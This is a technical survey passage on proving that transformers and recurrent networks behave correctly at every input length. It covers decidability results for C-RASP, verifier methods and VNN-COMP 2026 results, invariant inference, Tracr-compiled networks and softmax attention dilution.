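Yang and colleagues explain that this is consistent with earlier results because those results cover only restricted classes of programs and transformers. Chen and colleagues calculated test lengths for certain two-layer C-RASP programs, but these programs can't use a constant in a condition such as "at most 4 more *a*'s than *b*'s". Izzo, Nichani and Lee did the same for certain two-layer transformers, but these can't contain functions that jump suddenly from one value to another. All known translations from C-RASP into transformers use such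 a jump, apparently because they need one to check that two counts are exactly equal.

### What rounding changes

The undecidability result for transformers requires attention to add up its totals without rounding, though the transformers round everything else to a fixed number of bits. The first section's theorem matching C-RASP programs with transformers uses "fixed precision" in this same sense.

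If the attention weights are rounded too, the network can do much less. Suppose it stores each weight as a multiple of 1/256, rounding down. When it spreads its attention evenly over 300 positions, each weight of 1/300 is rounded to 0, so it receives no information from any of them. Such a network can detect whether a symbol has occurred at least some fixed number of times, but it can't compare two counts that both keep growing.

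Yang and colleagues show that these fully rounded transformers, without position vectors, correspond to a restricted language called C-RASP₊, whose programs can add counts and compare the total with a constant but can't subtract one count from another. For these programs a test length does exist that is exponential in the size of the program. No general limit can be much lower. A program that accepts only the string of one million *a*'s is short, since the number takes 20 bits to write down, but tests on shorter strings would never show that it accepts anything.

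The fully rounded transformers for which these questions are decidable cannot perform some tasks correctly at every length. One is matching brackets, because the balanced-bracket program compares two growing counts. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) points out that the precision must grow with the input even when brackets may nest only to a limited depth. At most, one could prove that a fully rounded transformer matches brackets correctly up to some maximum length.

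Unique-hard attention, which puts all the weight on one position and breaks ties by taking the first or the last, makes verification even harder. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that small transformers of this kind can check very long calculations. The input is a list of numbered cells, such as 0000, 0001, 0010, up to 1111, each with a symbol. The transformer can check that the numbers go up by one and that neighbouring symbols fit together. With N-bit cell numbers there are 2^N cells, enough to store a counter that runs up to 2^(2^N). For N = 10, the counter's limit has 309 digits. They use this idea to build small transformers whose shortest accepted string has a length doubly exponential in N.

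The table below shows how hard it is to decide whether a program or network accepts any string. For NP-complete problems, we can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one in every case. NEXPTIME is the equivalent of NP with exponentially more time for checking. EXPSPACE problems can need memory exponential in the size of the network. The result for C-RASP₊ comes from *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

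| Program or network | Difficulty | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | undecidable | Yang and colleagues |
| Hard attention averaging over ties, powerful position vectors | undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| The same, up to a maximum input length | NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits throughout, repeating position vectors | in NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
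| Fixed number of bits throughout, any position vectors | decidable, at least as hard as NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unique-hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| C-RASP₊ | NP-complete | Zetzsche and colleagues |

The third row has two entries because the difficulty depends on how one writes the maximum length. A limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits, so a short problem description can allow very long inputs. Writing the limit as a million separate marks makes the description as long as the longest inputs, so the problem counts as easier relative to its size.

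These are worst-case results. They show that some networks of each kind are hard to check, but a particular network may be much easier.

Bergsträßer and colleagues note that when a computer rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order in which it adds the numbers. Their results for rounded arithmetic therefore assume a fixed order. If the order can vary between runs on real hardware, the same weights may not define a single function to verify.

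### Fewer tests, or longer ones

An exponential test length still means a doubly exponential number of strings. Zetzsche and colleagues reduce this number by testing only strings that are short when repetition is compressed. For example, a million *a*'s followed by a *b* becomes a¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰b. If two C-RASP₊ programs or two one-layer C-RASP programs differ, they differ on some string whose compressed form is at most polynomially longer than the programs. There are only exponentially many such strings, so exponentially many tests are enough.

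The proof translates a program into an automaton with counters and considers a run that accepts some string. Cutting out all the loops leaves a short run whose counters no longer end at the right values. A few kinds of loop, each repeated many times, are enough to correct them. The resulting string is long but repetitive, so it compresses well.

C-RASP can't express parity in general, but it can if the string contains at most 2k *a*'s, by listing the allowed totals 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 2k. The C-RASP conjecture therefore predicts that transformers will generalise to longer inputs on this task for any fixed k, but in experiments they fail at moderate values such as k = 50. Zetzsche and colleagues point to the size of the program, which grows in proportion to k, so that their upper limit on the number of training strings needed is exponential in k. For "more than k *a*'s", the program only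 has to contain the number k, and the limit is polynomial in k. Transformers do well on that task, as expected. Because these are only upper limits, they are consistent with the failure on parity but don't prove that the task needs so many examples.

Henry and colleagues prove directly that if two fully rounded transformers without position vectors agree on all strings up to a test length C, they agree on all strings. Such a transformer in effect records only which kinds of internal value have occurred so far. Kinds are never removed from this record, so an automaton that compares the two transformers never returns to a state it has left. If the transformers disagree on a long string, we can delete every symbol that leaves the automaton in the same state, and the remaining string still leads to the disagreement. Its length is at most the number of steps in the automaton's longest chain of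 states.

This is often much smaller than the number of states, but the researchers' estimates of it are still enormous. They give two formulas for C, and one can use whichever gives the smaller result. The first includes the number of values in the number format, raised to the power of one more than the width of an attention head. With 16-bit numbers and a width of 64, that factor alone is about 2¹⁰⁴⁰. The second doesn't depend on the width, but it grows with the alphabet size and contains a constant that depends on the number format. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet give realistic numbers for specific networks.

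Their result on the trade-off between the number and length of training strings may be more useful in practice. Suppose the alphabet has two symbols and the longest chain has 20 steps. In the worst case, each random symbol has a one-in-two chance of moving the automaton one step along the chain. About one in a million random strings of length 20 then reaches the end, compared with 56% of strings of length 40. According to their formula, doubling the length of the strings would reduce the number needed by a factor of more than half a million. In experiments with ordinary training, transformers also generalised from far fewer examples when the strings were longer, though the researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly.

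### Guarantees about learning procedures

Several of these results are about how much data is enough for a learner to identify the correct function. Such a theorem may not establish anything about a particular set of weights. The clearest example is Huang and colleagues' theorem about an idealised learner.

For each length n, this learner chooses a transformer that accepts inputs of up to n symbols and matches the target function on every input of up to n/2 symbols. Among all such transformers, it must choose one with nearly the lowest penalty. The penalty adds up quantities such as the number of layers and attention heads, the size of the weights, the number of bits, and how strongly the position vectors draw attention to distant positions. The researchers prove that if a limit transformer, which has no maximum input length, can compute the target function while using position only in certain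 restricted ways, then there is a length N₀ beyond which every transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs it accepts.

The proof works by elimination. The penalty never rises above a fixed level, so the transformers the learner chooses are versions of finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are long enough to show the mistake, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. For adding numbers or copying strings with repeated symbols, no suitable limit transformer exists, and the penalty must keep rising as the inputs get longer.

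This theorem doesn't apply to a network trained in the usual way, because ordinary training uses only a sample of the inputs and doesn't search for the lowest penalty. Even someone who ran the ideal procedure wouldn't know whether they had reached N₀, because its value is unknown. Each transformer the theorem covers is correct only up to its own maximum length, which is twice its training length.

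Henry and colleagues give both types of guarantee. Their theorem on random training strings is about a learner that, for example, draws random weights until it finds some that fit the data. With high probability, the chosen transformer has a low error rate at all greater lengths, but it may still make errors. Their test length C applies to any two given transformers. If one is the trained network and the other is known to compute the specification, then agreement on every string up to length C would prove that the network computes the specification at all lengths. The sizes of both transformers are known here, whereas a learner has to assume a limit on the size of an unknown target, so the only obstacle is the number of strings to check.

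### What undecidability does not rule out

These undecidability results rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every network in a class, but it may still be possible to prove a particular transformer correct at every length. The emptiness problem is undecidable for depth-two C-RASP programs, yet the balanced-bracket program, which is one of them, has a correctness proof with only one starting case and two step cases. Sälzer and colleagues also note that their theorem doesn't exclude incomplete methods. A verifier that sometimes gives no answer can still be useful if every answer it gives is correct.

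Testing all strings in order of length will eventually find an error if the network makes one, although it may take a very long time. But the search never ends if the network is correct, so this method can't prove correctness.

No sound proof system can prove every correct program correct. Suppose one contained a proof for every C-RASP program that accepts nothing. A computer could then search all proofs and all strings in parallel, and for any program it would eventually find either a proof that the program accepts nothing or a string that it accepts. This would decide emptiness, which is impossible, so no such system exists. However, the programs in the undecidability proof encode arbitrary equations, and a network trained to add or match brackets need not resemble them.

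A proof can also be far smaller than the set of tests it replaces. If the repaired adder from the first section stores its carry as a 16-bit number, the general limit for automata would require testing strings of up to 65,536 columns. The proof by induction needs only 200 cases, because it treats all stored numbers above 0.5 alike, but a person or program has to notice that this is the right way to divide the stored numbers.

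## Automated verification tools

Each of the 200 cases in the induction proof for the repaired adder requires showing that one step of the network is correct for every stored number in some range. Neural network verifiers are programs that check such claims. A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the condition. If it shows that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the condition holds for every input in the region.

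The condition must be precise enough for a computer to check. Bollig points out that it is very hard to write down which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. For image classifiers, researchers therefore usually verify local robustness, meaning that small changes to one particular picture never change its label. The condition is easier to state for tasks such as addition, because we can define the right answer.

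### How verifiers bound a network's output

A small network from Bollig's lecture notes is enough to show the main methods. It uses the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0:

output = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

The last two terms add up to x₂, so the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and we want to prove that the output is at most 1.

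Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, calculates a range for each value in turn. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The second also lies between 0 and 1, and the third is always 0, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, because the method doesn't account for the first ReLU being large only when x₂ is small.

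Linear bound propagation, as in CROWN, tracks such connections by bounding each ReLU above and below with straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. With z = x₁ − x₂, the output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2. This gives a bound of 1.5, which is tighter but still not tight enough.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ and the output is x₁. Otherwise the first ReLU is 0 and the output is x₂. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1, the output is too, which completes the proof.

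A verifier that never splits the problem into cases is fast but must sometimes return "unknown". Repeated splitting will always reach an answer in principle, but a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good bounds help because they often settle a huge number of cases at once. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

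Constraint solvers treat the network as a list of equations, add the negation of the property, and search for values that satisfy all of these constraints. They have to make the same case distinctions, but they can use failed attempts to narrow the search. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* explains that the solver NeuralSAT, for example, records combinations of ReLU cases that turned out to be impossible and never tries them again.

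All these methods work through a fixed list of values. The first layer of a standard network has a weight matrix with one column for each input, so adding an input creates a different network that must be verified separately.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare their verifiers every year at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gained 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

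The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It solved 3,164 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one answer that the organisers marked incorrect. Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved and no incorrect answers. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

The 94% success rate may overstate how close the problem is to being solved, because the teams themselves vote on which benchmarks go into the main track. One of the new benchmarks comes from a harder test, in which the benchmark's proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers whose training was meant to make such proofs possible. About 5% of the questions were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, and 14% were for one classifier.

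The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of its problems let only one pixel vary. Most of the transformers were far smaller. One benchmark had two image transformers, each with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and its problems let each pixel change by at most 1/255 of its range. Another had image generators, some of them containing transformers, with up to 68 million parameters, but only five inputs varied.

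Memory is one reason for these limits, because bound propagation normally has to fit all its matrices on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes two ways to divide the memory load between two GPUs. Splitting every matrix halved peak memory but made the bounds hundreds of units looser on a six-layer network. Splitting only the weights reduced memory by 34–39% and left the bounds unchanged.

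### Language models

Researchers have recently applied verifiers to larger transformers, though only for very limited properties. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed the language models GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). They took one text at a time, let the numbers that represent its words vary slightly, and checked, for example, whether part of the attention layer would still focus on the same word. On GPT-2 medium, they certified 41.1% of cases, taking about 45 minutes per text. Their search for counterexamples found none in 90.9% of cases, so the property may hold much more often than they could prove.

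The variations were typically only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the region around a text contains no other text. Beyond the first layer, the results also depend on an estimate of the approximation error, which the researchers measured on samples and multiplied by a safety factor. This is reasonable engineering, but it doesn't prove that the error stays within the estimate.

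Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoided the depth problem by treating each layer separately. They bounded how much parts of a language model can differ from the simpler networks researchers use to interpret them when words are replaced by synonyms. Because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", they built a new region of inputs at each layer, so their bounds don't combine into a statement about the whole model.

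Like the competition's problems, all of this work is about inputs of a fixed length.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

A recurrent network can be turned into a standard one by unrolling, which means making a copy of its step for each input and feeding the state from each copy into the next. Take a network that stores a single number s, which starts at 0. At each step it reads an input x between 0 and 1 and replaces s with ReLU(0.5s + x). Unrolling three steps gives:

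```
s1 = ReLU(x1)
s2 = ReLU(0.5·s1 + x2)
s3 = ReLU(0.5·s2 + x3)
```

Unrolling the recurrent network for three steps gives an ordinary network with three inputs, and a verifier can easily prove that s3, the state after the third step, is at most 2. The proof does not cover s4, which needs a fourth copy of the network and a fourth input. Unrolling 100 steps allows a verifier to check every length up to 100, but the unrolled network is 100 times as large as the original, and the proof still does not cover length 101.

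The same applies to a transformer. Each input length gives a different network of fixed size, with attention averaging over one more position each time the length increases by one. Running the network on every input up to some maximum length is also impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of strings grows exponentially with length, and that a verifier with access only to outputs may have to try them all. To do better, a verifier has to use structure in the network and in the set of inputs.

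### One step that covers every length

For the network above, the structure is the repeated step. The statement "s is at most 2" holds at the start, when s is 0. If it holds before a step, then 0.5s is at most 1, and adding an x of at most 1 gives at most 2. ReLU leaves the sum unchanged or, if it is negative, raises it to 0. So the statement also holds after the step, and therefore at every length.

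A standard verifier can do the important part of this proof by checking whether ReLU(0.5s + x) exceeds 2 for any s between 0 and 2 and any x between 0 and 1. This check has two inputs regardless of the sequence length.

The bound c must be at least 2, because a step preserves "s is at most c" exactly when 0.5c + 1 is at most c. If we try c = 1.9, the verifier returns the counterexample s = 1.9, x = 1, for which the step takes s to 1.95. If the step instead replaced s with ReLU(s + x), no constant bound would work, because s could grow by 1 at each step.

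VNN-COMP already includes questions of this type. One benchmark combines a controller, a model of the system it controls and a network that marks states as safe. The tools have to check, within a bounded region, that every marked state satisfies the safety constraints and that the system can't leave the set of marked states. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, but the benchmark shows that existing verifiers can handle the one-step part of an all-lengths proof if somebody provides the invariant.

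### Finding the invariant automatically

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, wrote a program called RnnVerify that looks for invariants itself. Finding one is undecidable in general, so it considers only bounds that grow in proportion to the number of inputs: after t inputs, a stored number is at most α × t, with a similar lower bound. For a network with one stored number, RnnVerify searches for α as follows:

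1. It tries the value halfway between the current limits for α.
2. It asks a standard verifier whether one step preserves the bound. If not, the bound is too tight, and it tries a larger α.
3. If the step does preserve the bound, it asks whether the bound implies the property. If so, the proof is finished. If not, the bound is too loose, and it tries a smaller α.

For these checks, RnnVerify turns each stored number into an ordinary input and adds one input for the time t, so the network grows by one neuron regardless of the sequence's length. When a layer has several stored numbers, the proof of each bound may rely on the other bounds, so loosening one can invalidate another. In that case, RnnVerify uses an optimisation solver to choose all the bounds together before the verifier checks them.

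The verification tool RnnVerify was tested on six networks that identify speakers from their voices. Each had about 220 neurons, with between 2 and 8 stored numbers in each recurrent layer. For 25 inputs and sequences of 2 to 20 steps, RnnVerify tried to prove that changing every input number by up to 0.01 could not move the second-ranked speaker into first place. It succeeded in 1,919 of 2,850 cases (67%), with a median time of about 5 seconds. In the rest, it didn't determine whether the network was vulnerable or the proof merely needed a better invariant.

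In a speed comparison with an earlier tool that unrolls the network, RnnVerify took 2.5 seconds for 180 steps, while the earlier tool had not finished after 24 hours. This is a speed-up of more than 30,000 times, but it was measured on a single question, using a smaller network that the earlier tool could read.

Every question includes a maximum number of steps, so these proofs do not cover all lengths as they stand. The form of the invariant also makes longer sequences harder to verify. In the example above, the smallest α that works is 1, so the bound after 20 inputs is 20, even though s never exceeds 2. Jacoby and colleagues also found that the stored values in their networks usually grew much less than the bounds did. A constant bound would suit such networks better, and if it still holds after any step that it held before, and implies the property, the proof needs no maximum length.

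Jacoby and colleagues planned to add more expressive invariants and extend the method to LSTMs. They also mention work from about the same time that encloses a recurrent network's states in polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes in many dimensions, and looks for a polytope that another step of the network doesn't enlarge. Recurrent networks seem to have remained a side topic since then. At least three tools in the 2026 competition, including α,β-CROWN, support them, but none of the benchmarks described in its report contains a recurrent network.

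### Verifying C-RASP programs

Jiang and colleagues verify C-RASP programs automatically by putting them into the step-by-step form that the first section described for balanced brackets. They translate each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which a program processes an endless stream of values one at a time. Each count becomes a running total. For the balanced-bracket program, the count of opening brackets becomes:

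```
Nl = if I = 0 then 1 else 0;
Cl = (0 -> pre(Cl)) + Nl;
```

Here `I` is the current symbol, and 0 stands for "[". `pre(Cl)` is the total at the previous position, and `0 ->` supplies a 0 at the first position, where there is no previous total. A special symbol marks the end of the string because Lustre streams never end.

To compare two C-RASP programs, Jiang and colleagues run both translations on the same stream and add a check that their answers agree when the end marker arrives. They give the combined program to Kind 2, a model checker, which tries to prove by induction that the check never fails. If the check fails on some stream, Kind 2 can return that stream, which translates back into a string on which the programs differ.

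The induction often needs an additional invariant besides the property being proved. Suppose one program counts opening and closing brackets separately and accepts when the counts are equal, while a second stores only their difference and accepts when it is 0. Agreement now doesn't prove that they will agree after the next symbol. If the counts were 3 and 2 while the stored difference was 5, both would reject, but after one more closing bracket only the first would accept. This state never occurs in practice, but to exclude it the proof needs the invariant that the stored difference equals the first count minus the second. Model checkers search for such invariants automatically.

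Jiang and colleagues combined the verifier with a search for new programs. The search makes random changes to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or", and favours versions that are shorter and classify more example strings correctly. The aim of "program minimisation" is to find a small program that accepts the same strings as a given specification. Whenever Kind 2 finds a string on which the two differ, the search adds it to the examples and continues. It succeeds only when Kind 2 proves that the programs agree on every string.

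This worked for 15 of 18 languages within the limit of 300 seconds. Verification took between 10 and 91 seconds per language. Some of the results were:

| Language | Rounds | Search (seconds) | Verification (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even-length strings of *a*'s | 4 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Strings containing "ab" | 6 | 2.2 | 12.5 |
| Balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 | 41.7 |
| Equal blocks of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s, in that order | 22 | 88.7 | 42.4 |

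In the balanced-bracket case, the best program the search found from example strings alone was right on 99.5% of new strings. Adding the verifier to the search produced a final program that was right on all of them.

In a second task, the program had to fit a set of labelled examples and accept only strings that a partial specification allows. This succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages.

Equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable, so no tool can decide it for every pair of programs. This limit evidently mattered little for these short programs, most of which describe simple textbook languages. It is less clear how well the method would work on programs hundreds of lines long.

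The specification can also be wrong. Jiang and colleagues print a program meant to check whether a string contains at least one *a*, but it checks for at least one *b*. This is probably a slip that doesn't affect their timings. A verifier would still accept a program as equivalent to the printed one, and the proof would be valid, even though the program does the wrong thing.

The verifier never examines a trained network's weights. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on many of the same tasks. For even-length strings of *a*'s, where the search found a correct program in a second, the trained transformer scored 53% on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols. A proof about a program applies to a trained transformer only if someone also shows that the transformer computes that program, and extracting a program doesn't by itself show this.

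### Linking the proof to the network that runs

A proof about a network's weights may not apply to the software that uses them. Suppose a network counts symbols by adding 1 to a stored number. It counts correctly at every length in exact arithmetic, but with standard 32-bit floating-point numbers it gets stuck at 16,777,216, because 16,777,217 has no exact representation and rounds back down. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would prove a property that the running network doesn't have.

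*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that this is a general problem. The verification methods it examines are not reliable for networks as people deploy them, and guaranteeing reliability would probably require too much computation.

VNN-COMP has also had to account for rounding. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the constraints by a small amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be scored as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran each proposed counterexample on a fixed version of standard software. If the network's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the counterexample didn't count as evidence against another tool's proof.

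Researchers typically define a network in one system, export it to a standard file format and give that file to a verifier, which can introduce further mismatches. If the systems differ even slightly in how they pad short inputs or which positions attention may use, the proof may apply to a different network from the one the researchers defined.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) gives a network a single definition in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. It represents the network as a graph of basic operations, each with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph for training, running and verification. One can interpret the network's numbers as exact real numbers, as 32-bit numbers with explicit rounding rules, or as intervals for bound propagation. In the counting example, one could then see the difference between exact and 32-bit arithmetic within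 Lean.

*TorchLean* separates finding a proof from checking it. An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can search for bounds on a GPU and export them as a certificate. Lean then checks the certificate against the graph, so nobody has to trust the tool. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal.

*TorchLean* can use fast GPU routines, but these are ordinary code outside the proof, so users must test or assume that they match the definitions. Explicit rounding is slow. One stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with explicit 32-bit arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in the usual software.

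So far, the methods inside Lean have proved robustness in 6 of 30 test problems for networks that classify handwritten digits, while an outside tool found sufficient bounds for 13. Even the 6 proofs relied on Lean's fast built-in floating-point arithmetic, which its proof checker can't verify.

These problems all had a fixed size, but a Lean theorem can cover every length n, and *TorchLean* already defines some sequence layers as repeated steps. The proof that s never exceeds 2 could therefore become a Lean theorem about every sequence, using a verifier's certificate for the single step and a short induction over the length.

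## Networks built or compiled from a known program

A compiled network has weights calculated from a program rather than learned from data. Its designers know in advance which algorithm it should run, so they can prove the program correct before calculating the weights, instead of looking for a proof after training. But that proof covers the network only if the weights reproduce each of the program's operations at every input length.

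### From a program to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler that turns programs in RASP, the language from the first section, into transformer weights. One of their examples computes, at each position, what fraction of the symbols so far are "x":

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
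```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the 1s and 0s over the selected positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and computes every value each operation could produce. It then translates each operation into a piece of a transformer, arranges the pieces in layers and fills in the weight matrices. Every variable has its own place in the list of numbers the transformer holds at each position. In this example the list has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, including which symbol is present and at which position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

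The three lines of the program become two working parts:

- **Per-position step.** A lookup table writes 1 into the `is_x` place wherever the symbol is "x".
- **Selection and aggregation.** An attention layer gives a score of 1 to each pair of positions that meets the condition and 0 to every other pair, then multiplies the scores by 100. After softmax, the selected positions share almost all the weight equally. The layer averages `is_x` with these weights and writes the result into the `frac_prevs` place.

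A RASP selection can be empty, but softmax weights always add up to 1. Tracr therefore puts a start symbol before the input and can give it a score of 50, so that it receives the weight only when nothing else matches. The start symbol can also be used to count selected positions. If it is always selected and is the only position that holds a 1, the average over it and w other selected positions is 1/(1 + w), and the next per-position step can calculate w from that average.

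The RASP program works at every length, but the network Tracr compiles from it works only up to a maximum length, which the user must choose before compiling. Tracr needs this maximum because it encodes position with a separate number for each possible position and has to list all the values an operation can take. Yang and Chiang's compiler for C-RASP avoids this limit because it uses no position vectors.

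### Why softmax fails at some length

Tracr's factor of 100 makes softmax attention behave almost like hard attention. Suppose that one position should receive all the weight, and that its score is g points higher than the score of each of the other n − 1 positions. Softmax then gives the right position

weight = e^g / (e^g + (n − 1)) = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g)).

For g = 10, this is 90% at about 2,450 positions and 50% at about 22,000. If the right position holds a 1, the others hold 0s and the next layer treats anything above 0.5 as a 1, the network reads the value correctly only up to about 22,000 positions, and tests on shorter inputs would not reveal the error.

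A larger gap only postpones the failure. Each extra point of gap multiplies the failure length by e (about 2.7). With Tracr's gap of 100, the weight falls to one half at about 10⁴³ positions, so the maximum length chosen by the user limits the network long before dilution does.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that dilution is unavoidable under general conditions. If all scores for an input of length n lie within a fixed range of width δ, no position can have a weight above e^δ/n, so every weight falls below any given threshold once n is large enough. Scores stay within a fixed range when the network has a finite set of input vectors, because every layer is continuous and keeps bounded values bounded.

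*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) proves that one of its hard-attention constructions also works with softmax on inputs up to any chosen maximum length, if the attention scores are multiplied by a large enough factor. The factor is chosen after the maximum length, so the theorem doesn't give one factor that works for all lengths.

Dilution is harmless when attention should spread evenly. The balanced-bracket program needs only averages over all earlier positions, and equal scores give equal weights at any length. The difficulty arises when one position, or a few, must outweigh a growing number of others. At least three changes to the attention layer keep a proof valid in that case:

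- **Hard attention.** The other positions get a weight of exactly zero, so their number doesn't matter.
- **Scores that grow with length.** If the gap is c × ln n, the right position's weight is about 1/(1 + n^(1−c)). This approaches 1 when c is greater than 1, but it stays near one half when c equals 1 and approaches 0 when c is smaller.
- **Sparse attention.** *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) studies a replacement for softmax called α-entmax, which gives exactly zero weight to scores far enough below the top. With α = 1.5 and one right position, a gap of 2 is enough at every length.

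*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise concludes that the gap must grow in proportion to ln n. Scaling by length is also practical. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) uses it to search very large document collections, multiplying the scores by s × log n, with s starting at 0.43. If the logarithm is natural and s keeps that value, the gap before scaling must exceed 1/0.43, or about 2.3, for the right position to keep its weight. The scaling doesn't ensure this, so a proof would still have to show that the gap always exceeds that level.

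### Test cases with a known answer

Researchers can use compiled networks to test other methods, even when the networks have a maximum input length. A method for reverse engineering a network should recover the program that the network was built from. Researchers could also test a verifier, which is wrong if it returns a counterexample for a correctly compiled network or a proof for a network compiled from a program with a deliberate bug.

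Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled networks as "a minimum bar", since these networks are unusually easy to read. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable is stored in its own place. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) also warns that results on compiled networks may not generalise to networks trained in the usual way.

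Lindner and colleagues made compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses all the variables into fewer numbers, while keeping every other weight fixed. The training penalised differences from the original network in the output and after each layer. The "x"-counting program fitted into 6 numbers instead of 14 without losing accuracy.

For a sorting program, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its values after each layer and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The original used a separate number for each position a symbol might move to, whereas the compressed network apparently stored the position as one number. Compression was a mild form of training that explicitly rewarded staying close to the program, but it still changed how the network represented one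 of the program's variables.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained new transformers to imitate compiled ones. They replaced an internal value in both networks with the value from a different input, and penalised the new network if the two outputs then differed. In an earlier version of this training, parts of the new network with no counterpart in the program could still affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also swapping values in those parts and penalising any change in the output.

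The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these to compare methods that search for the components responsible for a network's behaviour. ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes, clearly did better than a method that learns which components to switch off. Earlier comparisons on other networks had not settled which of the two was better. A faster method that uses gradients to estimate the effects of removing connections did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

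These scores depend on the new networks running the programs. The evidence is that each of the 16 main networks responded correctly to 100% of the swaps on a random sample of inputs. This is much stronger evidence than accuracy alone, but it covers only the sampled inputs.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) tried to tell whether two networks share an algorithm by comparing their internal values, without first working out what the algorithm is. They used the same training method to make 100 networks from each of six RASP programs, which decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four programs sort the list, and two count to detect duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting programs scored 0.43 on average when compared within their group, and 0.01 when compared with the counting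 programs.

The measure therefore separates the two kinds of algorithm well, but it doesn't show that two networks agree on every input. Sun and Toneva report only that all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so some may make errors that their programs don't. The lists are also all the same length.

### Compiling ordinary programs

Few people write algorithms in RASP. Textbook algorithms usually assume a word-RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any of its numbered memory cells in one step. Each cell holds a word of w bits.

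*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how to build transformers that run word-RAM programs by writing out intermediate steps. Whenever the program stores a value in a memory cell, the transformer writes the cell's number and the new value in binary. To read a cell, it finds the latest entry with that cell's number. The program's current line number is also stored in a cell, so at each step the transformer reads the line number, reads the values that line needs, calculates the result and writes it down.

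The proof is by induction over the program's steps. The invariant is that the latest entry for each cell matches that cell's contents in the real machine. Writing a new entry updates one cell and leaves the others unchanged, so the invariant still holds after the step. The number of symbols the transformer needs per step is at most proportional to w².

Longer inputs need more memory cells and therefore longer cell numbers. Sixteen bits can distinguish only 65,536 cells. In one version of the construction, Li and colleagues fix the number of bits used in arithmetic and widen the network as the input grows, so longer inputs need a different network with more weights. In two other versions, the weights stay the same, but the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length. Those versions also need an addition to the usual architecture, either a recurrent layer or a way to pass lists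 of numbers from one written step to the next. All three use hard attention.

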